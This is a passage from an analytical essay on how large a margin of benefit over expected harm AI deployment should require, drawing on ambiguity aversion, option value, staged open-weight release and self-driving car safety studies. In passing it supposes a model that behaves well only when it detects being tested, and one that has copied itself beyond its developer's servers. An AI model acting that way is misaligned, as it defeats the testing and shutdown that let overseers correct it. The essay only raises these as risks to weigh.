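With this range, even complete pessimism about the odds gives a ratio far below Saunders's factor of ten. Maxmin would require a factor of ten only if the top of the range were ten times the midpoint, but the top of a range that starts at zero is only twice the midpoint. Reaching ten this way would require comparing the benefits with a best guess near the bottom of the range.

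### The case for a margin

The argument from ambiguity aversion to a margin goes like this:

1. Nobody can justify a single figure for the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe, only a range.
2. It is rational to give extra weight to the worse end of such a range.
3. Someone can say where the worse end lies.
4. The benefits of deploying, and the consequences of not deploying, are less ambiguous than the harms.
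5. So developers should deploy only if the benefits exceed the midpoint harm by a margin.

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that some probabilities can't be justified. Suppose you see a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and don't know either word. You could say there is a 50% chance that all cydophines are abordites, but you'd have just as little reason to say 50% about semi-cydophines or super-abordites, and your answers would soon be inconsistent. Gilboa and his coauthors think it is irrational to invent a number and then act as if you had grounds for it.

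A developer has to decide whether to deploy even when the chance of harm is unknown. Deploying the example system amounts to betting that this chance is below 1%, but making the bet provides no evidence that it is. Developers do know far more about their systems than you know about cydophines, so their ignorance about AI risk justifies a range of probabilities that is usually narrower than 0% to 100%.

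Gilboa and colleagues suggest that when the evidence is insufficient, there may be no perfectly rational choice, and they don't conclude that everyone should use maxmin. People can fall back on a default, such as not going to war, or consider the worst case. Each approach has its faults, as does picking an arbitrary probability. On this view, a regulator may reasonably demand a margin for ambiguity but would not be making a mistake by leaving it out.

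### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake. They count a choice as rational if you would stand by it after someone explained its implications, a test that defenders of ambiguity aversion also accept. They think people would abandon Ellsberg's choices after seeing what those choices lead to when decisions come in stages.

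In one of their examples, you can pay $3 for a side bet that wins $10 if the ball is yellow. You then learn that it isn't yellow, and you have to bet on red or blue. A maxmin chooser who sticks to the original plan bets on blue if they paid the $3 and on red if they didn't. But the urn is the same in both cases, and the $3, if paid, is gone whichever color they choose, so having paid it should make no difference.

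Another of their objections is that ambiguity aversion can make people refuse free information. This could easily happen in AI testing. Suppose everyone agrees that the example system has a 0.8% chance of causing the harm, so even a maxmin developer would deploy it. A free test counts how often the model mentions that it is being tested, and high and low counts are equally likely. But nobody knows how to interpret the result. Perhaps a high count means that the model behaves well only when it detects signs of being watched, so a high count raises the chance of harm to 1.2% and a low one reduces it to 0.4%. Or perhaps a high count is a sign of honesty, and the two figures are reversed.

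After the test, the chance of harm is either 0.4% or 1.2%, and the developer can't tell which. A maxmin developer now refuses to deploy whatever the result, and one who foresees this will prefer not to run the test. A developer who considers the two interpretations equally likely still puts the chance of harm at 0.8% after either result, and so has no reason to avoid the test.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such a person avoids information because their preferences will change after hearing it, not because they dislike it. If the developer could bind itself in advance to deploy regardless of the test's result, running the test would do no harm, and a more informative test would be useful. Because it can't, the only way to commit to its original plan is to avoid the test. Siniscalchi compares this to a smoker throwing away the cigarettes.

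The title of Siniscalchi's reply refers to a trade-off among three things: allowing any attitude to ambiguity, judging each decision only by what can still happen, and carrying out the plan that looked best at the start. Expected utility satisfies the last two but not the first. Siniscalchi gives up the third, and thinks the choice is a matter of taste. He too dislikes letting past costs affect later decisions, but says no principle of rationality obliges everyone to feel embarrassed by it.

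A margin that grows with ambiguity gives developers a reason to avoid any test that might produce confusing results. A regulator can make such tests compulsory and decide beforehand how each result will affect approval. But following that plan may mean approving a system that looks too ambiguous to pass once the results are in. If the regulator refuses, the test will have blocked a system with a known risk of 0.8% without providing any useful information about it.

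In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the usual theories don't show why ambiguity aversion is rational. He thinks people should instead look for robust choices, which don't depend on arbitrarily picking one probability from many reasonable ones. He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods. A life of faith is worth +9 if you follow the right god, −11 if you follow the wrong one and −1 if there is no god. A secular life is worth −10 if there is a god and 0 if there isn't.

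Someone who gives 80% weight to the worst case and 20% to the best prefers any one of the faiths to a secular life. Nothing favours one faith over another, so the person might as well choose at random. But with more than 20 faiths, choosing at random is worse than a secular life whichever god exists, or if none does. The weighted rule fails because it counts every faith's best case, even though at most one of the gods exists. A developer could make the same mistake with several AI systems, each of which would be hugely valuable only if a different speculative theory were true.

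### When someone else knows the odds

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people might make Ellsberg's choices by mistake. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet with unknown odds often knows more than you do, or can influence the odds. If a stranger wants to bet on the colour of a ball from a bag that only the stranger has looked into, you have reason to be wary. People learn this wariness and apply it to experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them.

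But a regulator, unlike a subject in that kind of experiment, deals with a developer who has seen the test results, can choose which tests to run, and makes money if the regulator approves the system. Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves say that we should be cautious if others may be better informed and act against our interests. Their explanation of ambiguity aversion as a mistake is therefore a good argument for a margin when an interested party supplies the estimate. If the developer says the chance of harm is between 0.4% and 1.2%, the regulator has reason to suspect that it is closer to 1.2%.

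This argument is consistent with ordinary expected-value reasoning. The regulator adjusts the probability to account for how the developer's interests affect what it reports. If the adjusted figure is 1.1%, the system has an expected value of −10 and fails without any allowance for ambiguity. If independent testers with nothing to gain report the same range, the regulator has no such reason to move away from the midpoint. A margin based on distrust should therefore be smaller for systems that outsiders have tested thoroughly, whereas one based on a preference for known odds would be the same for the same range, whoever did the testing.

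### Who chooses the range

Under maxmin, only the worst probability in the set affects whether the system passes. If the experts' estimates range from 0.6% to 1%, the example system breaks even. If one more expert joins and estimates 5%, the system needs benefits of 500 units, however many experts disagree. Each expert in effect has a veto, so a developer can get a system approved by keeping pessimists off the panel, and an opponent can block it by adding one scientist with a high enough estimate.

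The usual defence, that the set should contain only reasonable probabilities, leaves open which probabilities are reasonable. For a superintelligent system, Collman, Rogero and Brewer would put the top of the range far above where most developers would, and neither side thinks it is being unreasonable. If the regulator excludes extreme views because they are improbable, it is already judging how likely different probabilities are, which maxmin was meant to avoid.

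The smooth model makes those judgments explicit, but a small change in the probabilities can still change its result greatly. Suppose the regulator gives 1% probability to the pessimist's 5% chance of harm and divides the rest equally between 0.4% and 1.2%. The expected net value falls only from +20 to about +16. In the smooth model with a = 0.02, the value falls from +5 to −171, because the function gives enormous weight to the very bad scenario. Other functions would be less sensitive, but someone has to choose one, and the evidence about AI doesn't help with that choice.

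The smooth model also faces the objection that a regulator able to say how probable each scenario is could average across them to get an ordinary probability of harm. A developer could then fairly ask why a good system should fail because the regulator dislikes how that average came about. The best answer is that the regulator doesn't fully trust its probabilities. But if that means they may be biased towards optimism, the regulator should correct them instead of adding a margin.

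### When not deploying is ambiguous too

Ambiguity about the benefits makes a worst-case rule stricter. If the example system's benefits could be from 60 to 140 units, the worst case combines benefits of 60 with an expected harm of 120, for a net value of −60. The midpoint net value is still +20, but maxmin now requires the benefits to be 40 units higher than before.

Ambiguity about what happens without the system can have the opposite effect. Gilboa and colleagues describe a health official who must decide whether to give newborns a vaccine that prevents deaths from a virus but causes some deaths itself. Nobody knows the probability of death with or without the vaccine, so refusing it doesn't avoid the ambiguity, and some babies will probably die either way.

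Suppose the example system's whole benefit comes from preventing a pandemic that would do 10,000 units of damage. Without the system, the chance of the pandemic is somewhere between 0% and 2%. The midpoint is 1%, so the expected benefit is still 100 units and the midpoint net value is still +20. The possible expected losses are:

| Choice | Best case | Midpoint | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 40 | 80 | 120 |
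| Don't deploy | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Maxmin now favours deployment, because a worst-case loss of 120 is better than one of 200. Under the weighted rule, the developer should deploy if the worst case gets more than a third of the weight, so greater pessimism strengthens the case for deployment here.

A regulator could get the opposite answer from the same numbers by using the worst case for net value instead. That case combines no chance of a pandemic with a 1.2% chance that the system causes harm, for a net value of −120. Comparing the two options separately gives the same answer as looking at the difference between them under expected value, but may not under maxmin. A rule that requires regulators to consider the worst case therefore has to specify which comparison to make.

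Subtracting risk from benefit first treats not deploying as a safe option worth exactly zero. That is reasonable for a new shopping assistant, because people can keep shopping as they do now. It is much less reasonable for a system that would defend against pandemics or cyberattacks, where the risk of not deploying may be as hard to estimate as the risk of deploying. For such systems, the regulator should compare the worst cases of both options, and ambiguity aversion may then be a reason to deploy a system even if the midpoint estimate of its net value is slightly negative.

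## Irreversible deployment and the value of waiting

A developer who holds a system back today can usually still deploy it next year, perhaps knowing more about its risks, but may be unable to take it back once it is deployed. This is a reason to require a margin even if the developer is indifferent to both risk and ambiguity and the estimate of +20 is exactly right.

### Forests, roads and a decision in two periods

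The argument comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who preserves a forest can still cut it down later, but cutting it down is irreversible. Henry proved that planners who replace every uncertain benefit with its expected value make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they ignore the option to decide later with better information. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts made this mistake.

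The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for the argument: the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and waiting brings information. Suppose all three hold for the example system. Its chance of harm is again either 0.4% or 1.2%, equally likely, but now tests will show which figure is correct by next year.

Suppose the good and bad cases are equally likely. If the developer deploys now, it gets +60 in the good case and −20 in the bad case, for an average of +20. If it waits a year to learn which case holds, it can deploy only in the good case, for an average of +30. Because that value arrives a year later, we multiply it by a discount factor, the value today of one unit received next year. Waiting is better if the discount factor is more than two thirds. At 0.9, waiting is worth 27, since the delay reduces the value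 of the good case by 6 and avoids the loss of 20 in the bad case.

The expected value of +20 compares deploying now with never deploying. Compared with waiting, deploying now is worth 20 − 27 = −7, so the bare rule correctly rejects it. The objection that a correct expected value needs no margin therefore holds, provided the estimate includes the option of deploying later. A margin is useful only when the estimate leaves that option out.

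To find the margin, let the benefits be B. Deploying now is worth B − 80, and waiting is worth 0.9 × ½ × (B − 40). The two are equal when B is about 113, which is 1.4 times the expected harm. Other discount factors give other margins:

| Discount factor | Value of waiting if benefits are 100 | Benefits needed to deploy at once | Ratio to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 93 | 1.17 |
| 0.67 | 20 | 100 | 1.25 |
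| 0.9 | 27 | 113 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 30 | 120 | 1.5 |

If the developer loses nothing by waiting, it should deploy now only if deployment would be right even after bad news. This requires benefits of 120. The maxmin rule gave the same figure for this range, but here the result does not depend on pessimism. The margin also grows with uncertainty. If the two chances of harm were 0% and 1.6%, which still average 0.8%, the required benefits at a discount factor of 0.9 would be about 145.

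### Quasi-option value

The value of the information differs from the advantage of waiting, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, complained that another economist had confused the two. A developer who waited a year, learned nothing and then deployed would get 0.9 × 20 = 18. The information raises this to 27, so it is worth 9 units, which Fisher and Hanemann call the quasi-option value. This value can't be negative, because the developer can ignore the information.

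The advantage of waiting can be negative because it includes the loss from delay. In the example, that loss is only 2 units, which leaves the advantage of 7. (The OECD chapter calls the 7 the "quasi-option value".) With a discount factor of 0.5, the information is worth 5 but the loss from delay is 10, so the developer should deploy at once even though deployment is irreversible.

There is little evidence about how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake. Respondents in effect valued the chance to learn more before committing at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

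### Dixit and Pindyck's factor

In the two-period example, all the news arrives at once. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, assumed instead that news never stops arriving. A firm can pay a cost that it can never recover and receive a project whose value keeps moving up and down at random. They found that with "surprisingly reasonable" figures, the firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed the theory in a 1994 book. If the cost is I, the firm should invest once the project's value reaches

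V* = I × b/(b − 1)

The number b describes how expensive it is to wait for a higher value. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, compare the firm to a shop choosing a price. Just as a higher price brings the shop more profit per sale but fewer sales, waiting for a higher value brings the firm a larger profit but delays it. If the project's value today is V₀, a dollar received when the value first reaches V is worth (V₀/V)^b dollars now. Raising the target by 1% therefore makes each dollar of profit worth about b% less today.

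Suppose the project costs 100, is worth 100 today, and b is 2. If the firm waits until the value reaches 150, it makes a profit of 50, worth 22 today. If it waits for 200, the profit is 100, worth 25 today. If it waits for 250, the profit is 150, worth 24 today. The best target is therefore 200, twice the cost, which matches the formula.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the formula for b:

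b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in the project's value. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly return that the owner gives up by waiting, as a share of the project's value. In the standard case, r and δ are 4% and σ is 20%, so b = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The result doesn't depend on aversion to risk. With the interest rate still at 4%, the factor varies as follows:

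| Volatility | Payout rate | b | Required ratio of value to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 1% | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 20% | 8% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 50% | 24 | 1.04 |

To apply this to AI, we can replace the cost with expected harm and the project's value with the benefits of deployment. The standard case, which gives a margin of a factor of 2, suits a factory that will run for decades. A successor may make an AI model obsolete within a year or two, so waiting a year gives up a large share of its benefits. With a payout rate of 50%, the required ratio falls to 1.04 at the standard volatility, and it takes a volatility of about 100% to bring it back to 2. The volatility could be that high, since people understand AI's risks so poorly, but nobody has measured it. Saunders's factor of ten would require a volatility of about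 80% even with the standard payout rate of 4%.

The factor b/(b − 1) assumes that the project's value moves by random percentages. Dixit and colleagues show that if it moves by random amounts instead, the firm should wait until value exceeds cost by a fixed amount rather than a fixed ratio. For example, if the value typically moves by 10 units a year, with no trend and an interest rate of 4%, the required difference is about 35 units, whether the cost is 80 or 8,000.

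### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Every sector can use an old technology or a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some of them can't switch back. Before the disaster, any sector can drop the technology freely, so adopting it can become an irreversible mistake only if the sector is still using it when the disaster comes.

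The longer AI is used without a disaster, the less likely it becomes that one will ever happen. In one numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best policy is therefore to deploy AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to add other sectors as confidence grows.

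Acemoglu and Lensman assume that output grows by 2% a year with the old technology, that half the sectors using the new one can't switch back after a disaster, and that the yearly damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if output grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because it makes the technology more dangerous as well as more useful. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a few decades' delay hardly matters.

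The 60-year figure depends heavily on the discount rate, though. Acemoglu and Lensman use 4%, only 0.2 points above the faster growth rate, so damage that grows at that rate counts as much as 500 years of constant damage. At a discount rate of 5%, it counts as much as 83 years. Their formula then puts full adoption at about 36 years with the slower growth rate and 32 with the faster one, so faster growth no longer delays adoption. The case for starting with the safest uses is more robust than any of these dates.

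In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector would correct this exactly, but the regulator would need detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. A simpler policy is to let low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely and bar the others from using it until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation. It is a rough way to require more of an AI system that runs a power grid than of one that writes advertisements.

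### Hosted access and published weights

How much of this applies to a given AI system depends on whether the developer can withdraw it. Suppose the example system's benefits and risks come evenly over time, so that with a discount factor of 0.9 a tenth of its total value falls in the first year. A developer who deploys now, and withdraws the system if the news is bad, gets 2 units in the first year and 27 from then on. The total of 29 is better than waiting, which is worth 27, and far better than deploying irrevocably, which is worth 20. If withdrawal is free and complete, there is no reason to wait and the margin disappears. (A catastrophe in the first year would still be permanent, but the estimate already includes that risk.)

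With hosted access, a company runs the model on its own computers and users send it requests, so the company can restrict the model or switch it off. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download a copy and run it indefinitely, and the company can't recall the copies.

Hosted access is not perfectly reversible either. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear they harmed learning. A company also can't take back instructions that a criminal has already received, and switching off its own servers won't stop a model that has copied itself elsewhere. If the chance that withdrawal fails is η, deploying the example system now is worth 29 − 9η, so the developer should wait if η is more than about 22%. It can therefore be right to release a system immediately as a hosted service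 but to wait a year before releasing the same system as a download.

Developers can also move from withholding a model's weights to publishing them in stages. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), published after the company released the weights of its Inkling models, proposes several steps before a developer publishes weights. The developer can offer monitored access, let customers adapt the model on its servers, or give access to vetted people who work on defences. At each step, it should "choose the most open option the evidence supports", and use what it learns to decide on the next. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become less so once defenders have used it to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. But defenders need access to capable models to do this, and each time a developer widens access, criminals also get more chances to misuse the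 model.

For Inkling, the company ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and adapted the model to bring out its most dangerous abilities. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open models already available. This decision was easier than the kind the stages are meant for, because the weights of similar models were already public. A model well ahead of every published one would be a much better test of whether a company will stop at an early stage when the evidence is bad.

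### When deployment provides the information

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann agree with critics that the conclusion changes if only development can provide that information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal value of plants in a forest without cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann think the second case is more common for environmental damage.

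An AI developer can test in private whether a model knows how to make a weapon, but may need real users to find out how people will misuse it or come to depend on it. When only real use can settle the question, a small release can be justified even for a system that fails the bare rule. Suppose the example system's benefits were 70 instead of 100. Its net value would be +30 in the good case and −50 in the bad case, or −10 on average. Releasing it permanently to 5% of users would lose 0.5 units on average. If that release showed which case was true, the developer could release the system to everyone else in the good case. That option is worth 12.8 units today, so the small release is worth about +12 overall, compared with 0 for refusing to release the system at all.

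Releasing a system to a small group first limits the risk only if the danger grows with the number of users. If one malicious user is enough to cause the catastrophe, a release to 5% of users may bring a twentieth of the benefits and nearly all of the risk. Developers can't limit published weights to a small group, since one person can copy them for everyone.

The small release also has to be informative. If a trial on 5% of users passes without a catastrophe, that is almost no evidence of safety, since even a hundred full releases without one would be weak evidence. The developer can learn only from lesser signs of danger, such as near misses or failed attempts at misuse, and has to know in advance which signs matter.

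Tests before deployment have a similar limitation. If next year's test of the original system, with benefits of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, is right only 75% of the time, then after a bad result there is still a 25% chance that the system is worth +60 and a 75% chance that it is worth −20, so its expected net value is exactly zero. Even a bad result wouldn't make deployment a mistake, so waiting for it is pointless. The test has to be right about 81% of the time to justify a year's delay. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that its most concrete research tests no longer registered improvements, which is awkward for this argument. If tests can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, spending a year running them mostly just delays the benefits. It may still be worth waiting for better tests, but a regulator that relies on this reason for a margin should be able to say what it expects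 to learn and when.

### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, a government that delays avoids spending money it might later regret spending, but the warming in the meantime may be permanent. For AI, the losses from delay include the deaths that a system would have prevented, which researchers have tried to measure for self-driving cars. In the two-period example, the discount factor accounts for all such losses. If a year's delay reduces the benefit of deploying by 40%, waiting is worth 18 and the developer should deploy now.

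Sometimes a developer can't wait. Pindyck notes that if a competitor is about to take a market with room for only one firm, the firm must invest now or never, and the ordinary rule of investing if expected benefits exceed costs applies. An AI developer in that position has little use for information that arrives next year. The public may still have a use for it, which is another reason a binding margin would do more than a voluntary one.

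In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers the harm of delay in the most extreme case, the launch of a superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 to 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch it now or never, launching would increase the life expectancy of people now alive unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%.

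Allowing for delay makes the answer much more cautious. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. Suppose a year of safety research cuts the risk from a launch by a tenth. If the risk is 50%, the chance of survival rises from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%, which far outweighs the deaths during that year. If the risk is 20%, survival rises from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%, so waiting saves roughly as many lives as are lost. If the risk is 5%, the gain is only about 0.5%, and more lives are lost by waiting than saved. For most of the risks and rates of progress that Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years.

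He thinks the most useful time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, so he assumes that they make rapid progress for the first few months and slower progress later. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. These results depend heavily on the assumed pace of progress, and there is no experience with superintelligence to check it against.

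In another version, the developer doesn't know how risky the system is and tests it repeatedly as safety work continues. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep waiting if they go badly, which on average gives better results than any plan that ignores the tests. A deployment rule could work the same way, with a margin that starts high for an untested system, falls as good results come in, and reaches zero when there is nothing more to learn by waiting.

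These calculations count only people now alive, and Bostrom says *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out other factors that matter for an overall verdict. The largest is probably future generations. If extinction also prevents billions of future lives, a small reduction in its probability can justify a much longer delay, because waiting a decade does little harm to those future people as long as humanity survives it. Two regulators who agree about every probability could therefore favor deployment dates decades apart if only one of them counts future generations.

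## What refusing good systems costs: the case of self-driving cars

Requiring a margin of benefit over risk blocks some harmful systems, but also some good ones. The people a refused system would have saved lose just as much as the victims of a harmful one, though they rarely find out. The size of the margin should therefore depend on how much harm each mistake does. For self-driving cars, researchers have tried to count the lives lost to each.

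### The two errors

A regulator can make two kinds of error: approving a harmful system or refusing a beneficial one. Let p be the probability that a system is beneficial, G the average gain if it is, and L the average loss if it isn't. Approving it is worth pG − (1 − p)L and refusing it is worth zero, so the regulator should approve if

p > L/(L + G)

| Loss from a bad approval, as a multiple of the gain from a good one | Required probability of net benefit |
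|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

This is an expected-value calculation with no extra caution added. Saunders's demand for a 95% chance of net benefit is exactly right if the harm from a bad approval is nineteen times the benefit from a good one. It is far too strict if the harm and benefit are equal, and too lax if the harm is a hundred times the benefit.

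In the version of the example system whose chance of harm is either 0.4% or 1.2%, approval gains 60 units in the good case and loses 20 in the bad case, so the regulator needs to be only 25% sure of the good case. If the regulator is 90% sure, approval gains 52 units on average, but a 95% requirement would block it. If the system were instead either harmless or 20% likely to cause the 10,000-unit harm, approval would gain 100 units in the good case and lose 1,900 in the bad case. The right requirement would then be 95%, and approving the system at 90% would lose 100 units on average.

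Officials have a reason of their own to be stricter than this, because they can expect an inquiry if they approve a system that kills people, but not if they refuse one that would have prevented deaths. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of US state road-safety officials complained that people expect self-driving cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands.

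### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND asked how safe self-driving cars should be before the public can use them. They compared requiring the cars to be 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

Each standard amounts to a ratio of benefits to harms. If human drivers would have killed 100 people, cars that are 10% safer prevent those 100 deaths but cause 90, a ratio of 1.1. The ratio is 4 for cars that are 75% safer and 10 for cars that are 90% safer. Saunders contrasted the lowest and highest of these ratios for AGI.

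RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than human drivers, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of all US miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and take 30 years to reach 80% of miles. These save 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

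According to passages of the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), launching early under the 10% standard saved more lives in the long term than waiting for either of the stricter standards under every combination of conditions, and in the short term under nearly all of them.

The effect of waiting can be roughly calculated. Suppose human drivers would kill 37,000 people a year, as they did in 2016, and self-driving cars cover 1% of miles in their first year. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 37 lives that year, and cars that are 75% safer would save about 280. Once the cars cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer, they would save nearly 27,000 lives a year. If a later launch delays the whole rollout, each year of waiting would eventually mean nearly 27,000 more deaths.

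By the same arithmetic, cars twice as dangerous as human drivers would kill an extra 370 people in that first year, but launching them would still save lives overall if it brought the mature cars a week earlier. Kalra and Groves don't propose this. But anyone who requires cars to be safer than human drivers from the first day cares about something besides the total number of deaths.

The result is only as good as its inputs. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list them: how much people would drive anyway, how fast ordinary cars get safer, how quickly people adopt the new cars and how much more they then travel, how safe the cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. They say that the model doesn't predict any of these. The most important assumption for the margin is that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads. If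 developers could make them 75% safer through private testing and simulation, a strict standard would delay them much less. (Kalra's spouse co-founded a robotics company that develops self-driving vehicles. RAND says this had no influence on the report.)

### Nobody knows how safe the cars are at launch

RAND's model treats the safety of the first cars as known. In practice, a regulator can only predict it, and Kalra herself said that how to tell when a car has reached a standard is a critical unknown.

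Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues for a much larger margin because fatal crashes are so rare that developers can't drive enough test miles to measure the death rate before launch. He suggests that they aim for cars they expect to be 100 times as safe as human drivers. Wrong predictions and harder driving conditions could easily use up a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 10 would allow for the public's higher expectations of machines and for the chance of an unlucky crash early on.

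If a typical error in the prediction is a factor of 10, then a 95% chance of beating human drivers requires a predicted crash rate about 44 times lower than theirs, so Koopman's figure isn't extreme. But 95% is the right level only if a bad launch does nineteen times as much harm as a good one does good, and for a small fleet that ratio is probably much lower.

Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, operates. Suppose a company launches a fleet that turns out to be twice as dangerous. After 3 million miles, it would have had about 23 injury crashes, about 11 more than human drivers would have had, and the regulator would very probably have noticed and stopped it. A good fleet can prevent far more crashes than that. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would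 have had over the same 271 million miles. Under the formula, a 1.3% chance that the fleet is good is then enough to justify launching it. This leaves out the damage to public trust and the unfairness to pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Even if those made a bad launch fifty times as harmful, a 40% chance would be enough.

The case for Koopman's margin is stronger when a company installs the same new software across a very large fleet at once, because a fault could hurt many people before anyone notices it. He points out that any change of software or territory can make past crash data a poor guide.

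### What an average leaves out

Engineers say a self-driving car has a positive risk balance if it causes no more harm than a human-driven car in comparable conditions. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats this as a minimum. He imagines that self-driving cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He argues that the public wouldn't accept this and would be right not to.

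He wants cars to have a positive risk balance, pose no significant increase in risk to any identifiable group, obey traffic laws, and drive as defensively as a competent professional. A very low death rate can't make up for running red lights. But once a car is no worse than human drivers on average, he sees no reason to hold it back until its average safety improves further. This is compatible with his factor of 100 if that factor applies to predictions and no longer applies once the company has measured how safe the cars are.

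So far the data don't show driverless cars shifting risk onto people outside them. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. But crash figures don't capture some of Koopman's concerns, such as robotaxis that drive past stopped school buses or block fire engines.

Koopman also objects to measuring safety per mile. If self-driving cars are 10% safer per mile but cheap rides lead people to travel 15% more, deaths rise by 3.5%, so he would count deaths per person instead. A reader replied that the extra trips have value too, and that society could also cut deaths by strictly enforcing a limit of 40 miles per hour on interstate highways, but shouldn't. The reader is right that a full count of net value has to include those trips. RAND's totals leave them out because they count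 only lives.

### Public trust

Kalra accepted one reason to wait, which was that a backlash against a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) similarly warns of a "winter" for the technology, and assumes society will want a death rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers.

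By RAND's figures, launching self-driving cars early saves 1.1 million lives if all goes well, and waiting until 2040 saves 580,000. If the 580,000 are certain, but an early launch could provoke a backlash that ends the industry for good and leaves no lives saved, early launch is still better unless the chance of that backlash exceeds 47%. If the backlash would only delay the cars until 2040, launching early loses little even when it happens. A short wait is easier to defend. One that reduces the lives saved by 5% is worthwhile if it prevents a 5% chance of permanent failure.

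Surveys suggest that people would be reluctant to use self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than the average driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that only 11% of the 873 Americans they surveyed would ride in one that was 10% safer. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did. Respondents were also less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human driver, at least when both were 75% or 90% safer than average.

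Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked people in China and South Korea which death rates they would accept, some for self-driving cars and others for ordinary ones. Respondents in both countries implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones, which means 75 to 80% fewer deaths. The researchers think RAND's permissive standard may backfire if early crashes put people off self-driving cars.

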